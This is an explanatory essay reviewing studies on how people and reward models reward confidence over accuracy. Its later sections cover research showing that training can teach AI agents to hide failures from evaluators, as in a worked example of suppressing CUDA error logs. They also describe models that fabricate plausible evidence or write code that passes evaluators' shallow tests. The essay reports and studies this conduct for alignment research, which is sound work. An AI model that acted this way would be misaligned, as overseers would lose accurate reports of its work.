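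Sah and colleagues suggest that the students judging stockpickers may have sided with the overconfident one because they paid less attention, since they made no forecasts of their own and apparently had no money at stake. Price and Stone's design may also help explain the result, because both advisers were equally accurate and their confidence differed by only 15 points, compared with 65 in the weight experiments. People may not notice a modest exaggeration even when they can see the results, which would leave advisers free to exaggerate a little.

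### What happens without feedback

The rest of the second experiment comes closest to the fair test described earlier, because Sah and colleagues varied confidence, accuracy and feedback separately. They assigned 131 people to receive no information about the adviser's accuracy. Another 126 could buy that information for one lottery ticket per photograph, when a perfect estimate earned only two tickets.

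| Feedback | Credibility: confident / unconfident | Credibility: right / wrong | Persuasion: confident / unconfident | Persuasion: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 3.40 / 3.62 | 4.34 / 2.69 | 0.72 / 0.63 | 0.82 / 0.53 |
| For sale | no clear difference | 3.35 / 3.06 | 0.77 / 0.54 | no clear difference |
| None | 3.54 / 3.20 | 3.34 / 3.40 | 0.93 / 0.60 | 0.77 / 0.79 |

Without feedback, confident advisers were more credible and much more persuasive, and accuracy had no effect on either measure. Participants still had the photographs and their own estimates, so they could in principle have noticed that an adviser was 20 to 40 pounds off every time, but they didn't. When asked how accurate their advisers had been, they gave accurate and inaccurate advisers the same average rating of 3.2.

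Participants rated a confident adviser who was right as less credible when they could not see the results (3.54) than when they could (4.41). Yet they moved just as far towards the advice, 0.89 of the way without feedback and 0.84 with it. Sah and colleagues suggest that participants had no other information to rely on. An evaluator who claims to be sceptical of unverified confidence may still follow it.

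### Whether distance itself makes the difference

Price and Stone varied confidence but not how much participants could learn about accuracy. The witness experiments gave people evidence about accuracy. Of the experiments on confidence described so far, only the second weight experiment changed evaluator distance while keeping the advisers the same, so it is the main evidence for the claim that distance raises the reward for confidence.

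Sah and colleagues analysed each feedback condition separately and report that confidence had a clear effect on persuasion without feedback but no clear effect with it. This doesn't prove that feedback changed the effect, because two nearly identical results can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for statistical significance. They report no direct test of whether feedback changed confidence's effect on credibility or persuasion.

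The published figures allow an approximate test of whether feedback had an effect. Confident advisers scored 0.22 points lower for credibility than unconfident ones with free feedback, but 0.34 points higher without it. This change of 0.56 points is about three times its standard error (the amount by which an estimate like this typically varies through chance), and would be rare if feedback had no effect. For persuasion, the advantage of confidence grew from 0.09 with free feedback to 0.33 without it. That increase of 0.24 is a little under twice its standard error, so the evidence is suggestive but weaker. The influence of accuracy on persuasion fell by 0.31 without feedback, a little over twice its standard error.

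The experiment supports both halves of the claim, most clearly for credibility. A confident adviser who was always wrong scored 2.39 when participants could see the results. When they couldn't, confident advisers averaged 3.54, with no sign that the wrong ones scored lower.

It is less certain how far this applies outside the laboratory. More than 90% of participants in both experiments were students, and the advice came as a line of text from an adviser they never met. The advisers were either right every time or wrong every time. Sah and colleagues also changed only the availability and price of information. Participants didn't need years of training to interpret the feedback or have to wait a decade for it. A client choosing a surgeon or an economic strategy faces those obstacles too, but can also use other signs, such as qualifications and recommendations. The results show that making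 information harder to get can increase the reward for confidence, but they don't measure how large the increase is in a particular profession.

### Confident advice gets checked less

Participants who could buy feedback did so only about 22% of the times it was on offer, and more than half never bought any. Those with a confident adviser bought it an average of 0.63 times out of a possible five, compared with 1.58 times for those with an unconfident adviser. Whether the adviser was right made no difference to how often people bought feedback.

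This may have been sensible from the participants' point of view. They had to decide whether to pay for feedback before seeing the advice on each photograph, and the feedback came only after their final answer, so it could only help them judge how far to trust the adviser next time. If they presumed that an adviser who claimed to be 95% sure was right about 95% of the time, they would expect to learn little by paying, and much more if the adviser was only 30% sure. But this reasoning benefits a bluffing adviser, because it presumes that the adviser's confidence matches their accuracy, which is what the feedback would have tested.

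The finding changes the earlier calculation of how often a client must check, which treated the check rate as fixed. In the weight experiment, participants checked 32% of the time when the adviser was unconfident and 13% when the adviser was confident. With the higher penalty in that calculation, an adviser gains by bluffing if the client checks confident answers less than about 14% of the time. Even a client who checks 22% of all advice can fall below that threshold, because only 13% of confident answers get checked if the client's checks follow the same pattern as the participants'. To discourage bluffing, a client therefore has to choose what to check without regard to how confident it sounds, or check confident advice more often.

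Participants who checked their advisers' accuracy also used the advice better. Among those who bought feedback at least once, confident and unconfident advisers were about equally persuasive (0.67 and 0.68), while accurate advisers were much more persuasive than inaccurate ones (0.91 and 0.50). Among those who never bought feedback, confident advisers were about twice as persuasive as unconfident ones (0.83 and 0.42). Some of this difference may arise because people who check are harder to impress in the first place, and Sah and colleagues caution against reading these comparisons as effects of the feedback. Participants who never bought feedback gave their advisers low credibility ratings, averaging under 3, but still moved most of the way towards the confident advisers' answers.

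### Listeners who distrust certainty

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, for financial advice, product performance and sports results. A reflective person may reason that nobody can be 95% sure what a share price will do, so an adviser who claims to be has misunderstood the problem.

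The same research found that people see an adviser as more expert when the adviser's confidence varies from one prediction to the next. An adviser could gain by lowering their average confidence if they varied it more. This cue can be useful, as with the invented adviser Chloe, whose client could tell from her varying confidence which answers to act on.

But an adviser can vary numbers without knowing anything. A consultant who has learned that clients distrust certainty can say 80% about one plan and 40% about another, and a client who never sees the outcomes can't tell whether the difference reflects knowledge. Reflective listeners punish the crudest kind of bluff, but they still judge by a sign that advisers can fake. This qualifies the central claim. When accuracy is hidden, evaluators reward whatever they take to be a sign of knowledge, which for many people, though not all, is high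 confidence.

### Overconfidence and status at work

A client can usually stop listening to an adviser, but colleagues' decisions about whom to follow can shape who leads a team for months. Colleagues have to judge each other's ability without measuring it directly, and even people who know each other well do this poorly. Anderson and Brion (2010) note in *Overconfidence and the Attainment of Status in Groups* that peers' ratings of someone's cognitive ability tend to correlate only modestly with that person's test scores.

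Confident people often gain status, but they may deserve it because they are more able, so Anderson and Brion tried to separate confidence from ability. They defined overconfidence as overestimating one's rank, such as believing one is in the top tenth of a class when one is in the middle. They defined status as the respect and influence a person had among their partners, and how much that person led and contributed.

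In one laboratory study, people judged strangers' personality traits from photographs and estimated how well they had done compared with other students. The researchers scored the judgments, so they knew whose high self-estimates were justified. Participants then worked on the task in pairs. A second study used the same task, but the researchers created the differences in overconfidence, so that other traits of overconfident people could not explain any difference in status. Another study followed teams that worked together for 15 weeks.

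Overconfident people gained more status in all three studies, and the effect lasted in the long-running teams. Their partners mistakenly thought they were more competent, and this accounted for the link between overconfidence and status. Anderson and Brion suggest that people who believe they are good at a task seem more at ease and surer of their opinions, speak louder and gesture more, and that others take this as evidence of skill.

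Across six studies, Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012, *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*) again found that overconfidence led to higher status in both short-lived and longer-lasting groups. They also found that overconfident people behave in recognizable ways that make them appear competent.

These studies show that groups can reward confidence that ability doesn't justify. They provide less evidence about whether being able to check ability makes a difference, because the researchers compared people who differed in overconfidence and did not compare groups that could check ability with groups that could not. Fifteen weeks of working together should give colleagues some idea of who is good at what, yet overconfident people kept their advantage. This suggests that ordinary contact at work may not teach people much about how able their colleagues are. Or they may have learned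 this and not cared much.

Participants in earlier studies were unlikely to discover each other's real abilities. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) let group members find out in the three studies reported in *When overconfidence is revealed to others*. The members still had a positive view of colleagues who turned out to be overconfident.

This finding fits poorly with the calibration hypothesis and suggests that feedback alone may not stop people overclaiming. In the weight experiments, people who could see the results gave their lowest ratings to advisers who had been confidently wrong. The findings may differ because the confident adviser in those experiments was wrong every time, and participants who followed the advice lost lottery tickets. A colleague who claims to be excellent but turns out to be average may still be pleasant and useful to work with. Group members may also see overconfidence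 as a forgivable trait in a colleague, whereas an adviser's only purpose is to be right. None of these explanations has decisive evidence, but they suggest that being exposed damages an overconfident person's standing most when the error harms the evaluator.

Another explanation is that some status doesn't depend on seeming competent. Psychologists distinguish prestige, which people freely give to those whose skill they admire, from dominance, which a person gains through assertiveness, pressure or intimidation. A domineering manager may still control a meeting after being shown to be mediocre at the task. If overconfident people tend towards dominance, they could keep their status after others learn how good they really are. The two routes are hard to separate, though, because dominance can work partly by creating a false impression of skill. Anderson and Brion cite earlier research in which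 dominant people gained status because others in their group thought they were more competent, although they were not.

A firm that promotes people based on their colleagues' opinions has reason to worry under any of these explanations. Anderson and Brion point out that high-status people have disproportionate influence over what a group does, and that overconfidence is associated with risky ventures and failure to see one's own weaknesses. The usual remedies, such as stronger checks on executives, apply only after overconfident people have been promoted.

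### Whether advisers believe what they claim

Overconfident colleagues in these studies sincerely thought they were better than they were. Anderson and Brion excluded people who boast to make an impression. Yet the argument about incentives seems to describe advisers who know better and choose to sound certain. Such advisers can stop overclaiming when it no longer benefits them, but sincerely overconfident people first have to learn that they are mistaken.

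*Strategically overconfident (to a fault)* (Van Zant, 2021) reports four experiments and a survey of people who give advice for a living. Advisers expressed more overconfidence than people who made the same kind of judgments in private. The difference between what advisers told others and what they privately believed pointed to self-promotion rather than self-deception or a wish to be helpful. Advisers raised their stated confidence above their private confidence when they knew others would assess their competence and when looking competent served their interests.

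That supports the incentive argument, since advisers responded to what they stood to gain. However, they kept overclaiming even after the people they advised had punished them for it. The calculations about checking assume that advisers notice when bluffing no longer benefits them and then stop. These advisers were slow to do so, perhaps because sounding sure usually works and a few bad experiences don't change the habit. If real advisers are similar, a client who starts checking will catch more bluffs right away, but the bluffing itself may take some time to decline.

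Anderson, Brion and colleagues found in the last two of their six studies that people who want status more become more overconfident, including when the researchers strengthened the wish for status. The reward for sounding able can apparently change what people believe about their ability, so an adviser who starts by exaggerating to clients may come to believe the exaggerations.

### Professions where feedback is slow or absent

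Missing feedback affects advisers as well as the people who judge them. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) examined when to trust an expert's intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose quick judgments were often excellent, while Kahneman had spent much of his career studying systematic errors in judgment. They agreed that the environment must contain regularities a person could learn, and that the person must have had a good opportunity to learn them through long practice with clear, prompt feedback. They also agreed that how confident an expert feels is an unreliable guide to whether the judgment is right.

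People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had a reputation for sensing which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He tested his suspicions by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between. Many of the patients he picked out fell ill because he had infected them. Anyone checking his predictions against the outcomes would have found them impressively accurate.

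This makes it difficult to learn about rewards by comparing professions. Suppose management consultants turn out to be more overconfident than weather forecasters. Clients may have rewarded the consultants for sounding sure. But consultants also rarely find out which of their recommendations worked, so they may have learned little from experience, which would make them overconfident even without the reward. A survey of the two professions couldn't separate these causes. An experiment such as the one by Sah and colleagues can, because the advisers were fictional and their confidence was the same whatever participants learned.

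In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock analysed predictions by 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. The experts whom the media sought out most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. This is what one would expect if editors and audiences value a decisive forecast and seldom check whether it came true. But the finding is a correlation. Overconfident experts may pursue publicity more eagerly, or years of being treated as an authority may make people surer of themselves. To test directly whether delayed feedback matters, researchers could examine whether fame and overconfidence still go together where audiences see the results the next day.

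Advisers also have some control over how easily others can check them. Sah and colleagues expect overconfidence to backfire on weather forecasters and sports handicappers, whose records are easy to consult. They contrast them with political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are often too vague, too conditional or too far in the future for anyone to assess. If a consultant says that merging two offices will raise profits by 8% within a year, the client can check the accounts, but no accounts could disprove an equally confident claim that the merger will "position the company for long-term growth", because it gives no figure or date.

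## What raters and reward models favour

Like the participants who guessed strangers' weights without feedback, the people who rate AI answers for training usually don't find out whether an answer was right. They could often look it up, but they have reason to hurry.

### Factual errors that crowdworkers missed

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to give each of 900 texts an overall score from 1 to 5. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. A second group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other error, and much more than factual errors did.

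Workers also agreed with each other less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), which are easy to see. Their instructions were to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, so finding the truth was mainly a matter of effort. *Tracing How Annotators Think*, a 2025 study, found that raters disproportionately skip the later parts of the answers they compare, possibly to save effort.

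Workers' general impressions of a text also affected whether they marked errors in it. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a text that answered a different request. Workers marked factual errors in these texts more often, although answering a different request doesn't make a text false.

For a second experiment, models wrote 1,500 more texts, many of them under a hidden instruction about style. One instruction was to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 texts themselves to estimate how many really contained errors. The table leaves out refusals.

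| Hidden instruction | Texts with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors about twice as often in assertive texts as in cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported less than a third as many errors as the researchers did. An instruction to use complex language had no such effect on the crowdworkers, so not every impressive style hides mistakes.

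The researchers knew what they were testing, and they concede that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. Their sample was also small, with no more than about 60 texts per style. By a rough calculation, the crowdworkers' undercount of errors grew by 17 percentage points between cautious and assertive texts, a little over twice the standard error of that increase. This is reasonable evidence that assertiveness makes errors harder to notice, but the exact percentages could easily change in a larger sample.

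### Why the correlation with quality doesn't settle the cause

Texts that seemed more assertive also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Raters may reward assertiveness, or, as Hosking and colleagues point out, they may see a text as more assertive because it is good. The second explanation is quite likely, because the question appeared under the heading "Persuasiveness" and asked how assertive and persuasive the text was. A rater who thought a text was good would naturally call it persuasive.

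The hidden instructions provide a little evidence that tone affects ratings, since the researchers chose the tone before anyone rated the texts, and the cautious texts got the lowest scores. But the instruction to be cautious also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% and tended to make answers shorter. In response to a request for a sloe gin recipe, one cautious model produced a disclaimer about its limited knowledge of sloe gin, then instructions for making ordinary gin. A rater would have good reason to mark that answer down for giving the wrong recipe, however confident it sounded.

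To find out what tone does by itself, researchers have to keep the answer fixed and change only the words that express confidence.

### Raters punish doubt more than they reward boldness

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for expressions of uncertainty and certainty in four datasets of chosen and rejected texts that developers had used to train a reward model. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Phrases such as "I'm 100% certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), the opposite of what would be expected if raters favoured certainty.

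When Zhou and colleagues compared texts in pairs, raters most favoured plain ones, which don't comment on their own reliability, such as "It's Nouakchott" for the capital of Mauritania. Raters chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

These differences are small, and the texts also differed in many other ways. The reward model trained on the data showed a far larger difference. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, with answers phrased in 30 common ways. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. The standard formula for turning scores into predicted choices converts the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged phrasing into a 99.7% chance that a rater would pick the plain one.

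The two comparisons aren't equivalent. Raters had whole texts to consider, whereas the trivia answers differed in little except phrasing, so phrasing had more chance to decide the outcome. Still, the tendency was mild among raters and almost invariable in the scores for short factual answers. These comparisons don't show whether training on such scores changes how language models behave.

Raters' tastes also depend on who they are and what they are reading. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a program to find the features that most consistently distinguish the two answers in a pair, then measured how each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, allowing for length. In HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered that chance by 14 percentage points. On Reddit, giving a definitive, unqualified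 answer raised it by 8 points. But in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, asserting a definitive opinion lowered it by 8 points, and declining to give an opinion lowered it by 14.

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, so we can't tell from their results whether raters let tone override accuracy. The feature that raters disfavoured in HH-RLHF also combines honest doubt with evasion. The results do rule out a taste for confidence shared by all raters.

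### Five recent reward models

A cleaner test is to keep the answer fixed and add or remove only the hedge. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five openly available reward models, four of which were near the top of a public ranking. The questions covered school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and all had known answers. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some of the answers.

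A reward model that can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones should score a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. But all five models scored direct wrong answers higher overall than hedged versions of the same answers. This held in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and the exception was one model on a set with especially plausible wrong options.

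Hedging a correct answer also made the reward models less likely to choose it over a wrong one, lowering their accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the ranking, chose a hedged correct answer to a mathematics question over an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. The smallest fall, 9.4 points, was for the older reward model that Zhou and colleagues had tested, but its accuracy had less room to fall because it was right only about half the time even without hedges.

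Skywork-Llama-8B's bias against hedging was nearly as strong on questions where the reward model itself was wrong, which makes the bias more harmful than if it had faded there. When the model ranked the plain answers correctly, it scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the question set. When it ranked them wrongly, the figure was still 87% to 100%.

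### Removing the penalty for doubt

Fein and colleagues found a fairly simple way to correct this. Inside a reward model, each question and answer becomes a long list of numbers, and the last step of the model turns that list into a score. The researchers averaged the lists for hedged answers, averaged the lists for the same answers stated directly, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, roughly the way in which hedging moves the numbers. If p is that direction, scaled to length one, and h is the list for a new answer, the correction replaces h with

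h − (p · h)p.

This removes the part of h that lies along p. Two answers whose lists differ only along p now get the same score, and nobody has to retrain the reward model.

The correction cut the average penalty for hedging a correct answer from 22.6 points to about zero. After it, the reward models generally scored the direct version of an answer higher when they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and the hedged version higher when they had not. The original scores had apparently contained some information about their own reliability, which the general penalty for hedging had obscured.

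The correction did not make the reward models better at recognising the truth. Their average accuracy on a broad benchmark for reward models was 70.1% both before and after, as expected, because removing a model's reaction to tone doesn't give it any knowledge of the subject.

Results were more mixed when Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. The reward model should favour the "high" label on questions it gets right and a lower one on questions it gets wrong. Removing the directions for these labels roughly doubled the correlation between the favoured label and accuracy in one model, from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half as much left it about the same as before. In that model, the same directions seem to carry both the bias and some information about accuracy.

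Fein and colleagues chose questions that each reward model answered correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favoured answers that agreed with the suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without weakening agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. The reward models also scored text slightly higher or lower if it resembled the style of particular language models. The researchers class both biases as having no simple fix.

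The history of answer length suggests that fixing one bias in a reward model may create the opposite one. Older reward models favoured long answers, so developers selected training data to remove that preference. Several newer models now favour short answers. One of them, from the Allen Institute for AI, picked a correct mathematics answer over a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56% when it was long. Removing a direction for length raised the figure for long correct answers to 76%.

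All of the tests of hedging used questions with known answers. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tasks people care about are hard to verify. These tests cannot measure how much hedging lowers the score of a correct answer when nobody knows which answer is correct.

### Vague answers do well too

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found that reward models favoured vague answers over specific ones, which suggests that the models do not simply favour boldness. They used a language model to rewrite answers into a specific version and a vague one of roughly the same length. In their example about exercise, the specific version is that it reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague version is that it helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being.

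On 100 questions about research on language processing, four reward models chose the vague version of the answer about 61% of the time. They disagreed with the majority of three human judges on more than half of the questions.

Unlike a hedged answer, a vague one such as "Exercise supports health" expresses no doubt, but it gives a rater almost nothing to check. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. The consultant's promise that a merger would "position the company for long-term growth" was also hard to prove false. Together with the results on hedging, this suggests that reward models favour answers in which a hurried reader would find nothing to object to. Open doubt counts against an answer, and so may a precise claim that could turn out to be wrong. This explanation goes beyond what either experiment tested,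 but it fits both results better than a simple preference for confidence does.

To measure human preferences on vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues used three of their own team as judges, because the questions needed specialist knowledge. The reward models had learned from other people's choices. Part of the gap between the judges and the models may therefore reflect a difference between specialists and ordinary raters, rather than something the reward models added.

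That can't explain everything, because crowdworkers judged the pairs that differed in jargon and preferred the version with more jargon only 21% of the time, while the reward models preferred it 47.5% of the time. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer had won 54% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues think that reward models turn slight patterns like this into much stronger rules. The preference for vagueness fell by about 30 percentage points after further training on examples in which the vague answer loses.

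### Raters who know more

If raters rely on tone because they lack knowledge, experts should give more weight to accuracy and less to confidence. Comparing experts with other raters would be the most direct test of evaluator distance in AI training. Few studies from 2025 and 2026 make this comparison, and those that do were designed to test something else.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowdworkers with trained experts on 21 aspects of empathic communication. Agreement between the groups was low, with a median of 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Crowdworkers were more easily satisfied, giving higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 aspects. But a rating of empathy can't be checked against a correct answer, as a date or a sum can, so it isn't clear that the crowdworkers were being fooled.

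Real experts are hard to find. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people had to decide whether "they" in a text was singular or plural. Crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who claimed none. Local students with relevant training were right 80.8% of the time, though they were not native speakers. The researchers suspect that the recruitment platform hadn't made clear what kind of expertise they meant. A developer who pays extra for self-declared experts could get judgments that are no more accurate.

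Experts seem to value admissions of ignorance. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), most of the specialists who tested AI systems on questions about academic papers preferred a system to admit a limitation rather than attempt an answer that might be unreliable. Several worried that believable fabrications would mislead other readers. But the study was a small set of interviews and observations that included no non-experts for comparison, and people who say they value candour may still score a confident answer higher.

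The best evidence on how much a judge's ability to check the answer matters comes from giving evaluators the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) did this with factual questions, using both human and AI judges. The people judged answers by whether they were correct and ignored the hedges, while the AI judges were influenced by them. Llama 3 8B, a small model of the time, accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers when they carried no comment on certainty, but only 48% when they were hedged. The larger Llama 3 70B was much steadier, accepting 95% without a comment on certainty and 92% with hedges.

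The result for people fits the central claim, since tone stopped affecting their judgements once they knew the correct answer. The findings also matter for the usual practice of replacing human judges with AI ones to save money. A weak AI judge can penalise doubt even when it has been given the correct answer, so supplying that answer is enough only if the judge uses it.

### How far users rely on confident answers

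Like raters, users must judge answers they cannot check, but users also have to live with the mistakes. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), bilingual participants saw hard trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. They relied on answers with emphatic openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

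The researchers multiplied these rates by how often models were wrong when they sounded certain, to estimate the chance that a user would rely on a wrong, emphatic answer. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, was wrong in 11% of its emphatic English answers and 15% of its emphatic Japanese ones, which gives a chance of about 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. For the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, the Japanese figure was 55%. The models hedged more in Japanese, as people do, but that didn't protect users, because participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English.

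Calling all of this over-reliance is a little harsh on the participants. Someone who trusted every emphatic answer from GPT-4o in English would have been right almost nine times in ten. Trusting confident answers was also reasonable in a game where Zhou and colleagues gave people feedback after each of 50 answers. Participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking it up. In one version, a third of the confident answers in the first 20 rounds were wrong, and participants relied on 73% of those wrong answers. But trusting every confident answer still gained about a third of a point per answer on average, so it was a sensible bet for anyone who didn't know the capitals.

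The harm was clearer in the last 30 rounds. The AI's expressions of confidence now matched its accuracy perfectly, but participants who had met the early overconfident answers made the right choice only 86% of the time, while those who had met an AI that was too hesitant at first recovered to 98%. The overconfident answers had also changed how people read hedges. Although every hedged answer in their version of the game was wrong, people who had seen the overconfident answers now relied on hedged answers 9% of the time, compared with 3% among people who had seen no such errors.

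## Whether training on such judgments teaches models to mislead

The biases of raters and reward models matter most if training passes them on to the language model. A reward model that gives hedged answers lower scores could still produce an accurate language model, as long as accuracy affected the score more than tone did. To test whether training passes on the biases, researchers have to train a model on imperfect judgments and compare its gain in approval with its gain in accuracy.

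### What training favours when the evaluator sees only part of the work

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this mathematically for AI agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions. In their analysis, the evaluator sees part of each attempt, guesses the rest, and prefers the attempt that seems more valuable.

Let G be the true value of a run and G_obs the value the evaluator expects after seeing the visible part. The evaluator's mistake on that run is one of two errors:

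overestimation: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Averaged over many runs, an agent's behaviour has a true value, J, and an apparent value to the evaluator, J_obs. The evaluator can overestimate or underestimate a run, but not both, so J_obs − J equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours the behaviour with the highest J_obs, because the evaluator's choices depend only on how runs look.

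Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both relative to the best possible behaviour. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes its work look more valuable, and the evaluator overestimates that value by more. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the value by less, but the agent does less valuable work. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning, but instead fills the hour with details of that work, which leaves the adviser better informed but the student worse off.

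Their main theorem is that if the best-looking behaviour looks better than the best behaviour but is actually worse, training must lead to at least one of these failures. Moving from the best behaviour to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the gap between them grows. That can happen only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

### An agent that hides its error messages

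In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only a log, and the agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of it, so a failed CUDA installation does not appear there.

Suppose the drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. The installation works half the time. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent never tried (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth −5), and so values the run at −2.

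| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

In this example, training favours hiding errors, although logging them is better. The evaluator already suspects a hidden failure half the time. But an openly reported failure is worth −4, and silence looks better unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that it conceals a failure.

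More suspicion can cause the opposite problem, overjustification. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers and collect 1 point. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values that choice at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA and logging the result is worth −2.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. Training therefore favours a risky installation that mainly serves to prove that the agent is hiding nothing.

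The gap between J_obs and J would disappear if the evaluator reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, because an evaluator who knew that the agent hid every error would read a silent log correctly. Raters don't have that knowledge. Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning algorithm an exact description of what the evaluator believed, which led to the best behaviour in three of four small simulations, once by luck. In the fourth, the one in the table, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the algorithm can't learn from the evaluator's choices how much they value each outcome.

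The theory covers evaluators who lack information, but not those who lack expertise or time. It also assumes that the evaluator weighs possibilities consistently and that training finds the behaviour with the highest apparent value. It predicts the direction in which training pushes a model's behaviour, but only an experiment can show how much a real model's behaviour changes.

### Better arguments for wrong answers

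The best-known experiment is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters, small for the time, on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long text, typically about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to solve a problem in Python.

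For reading, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically tried two or three simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and more strongly than the programs' actual correctness did (0.49).

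People then judged the model's answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 evaluators of the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the text and had three minutes per judgment. The ten evaluators of the programming task, students with Python experience, had ten minutes per judgment and could run the code. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments.

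Correctness barely changed in any version of the experiment. The table gives the other results. The false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before / after | False positive rate, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
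| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become lazier. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the version, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people. The programming result is the least certain statistically, with only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

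Wen and colleagues read the answers and found that the reading models invented evidence both before and after training. The invented evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical before training, but plausible afterwards. When asked about the effects of moving research funds to open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program written for the same problem before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

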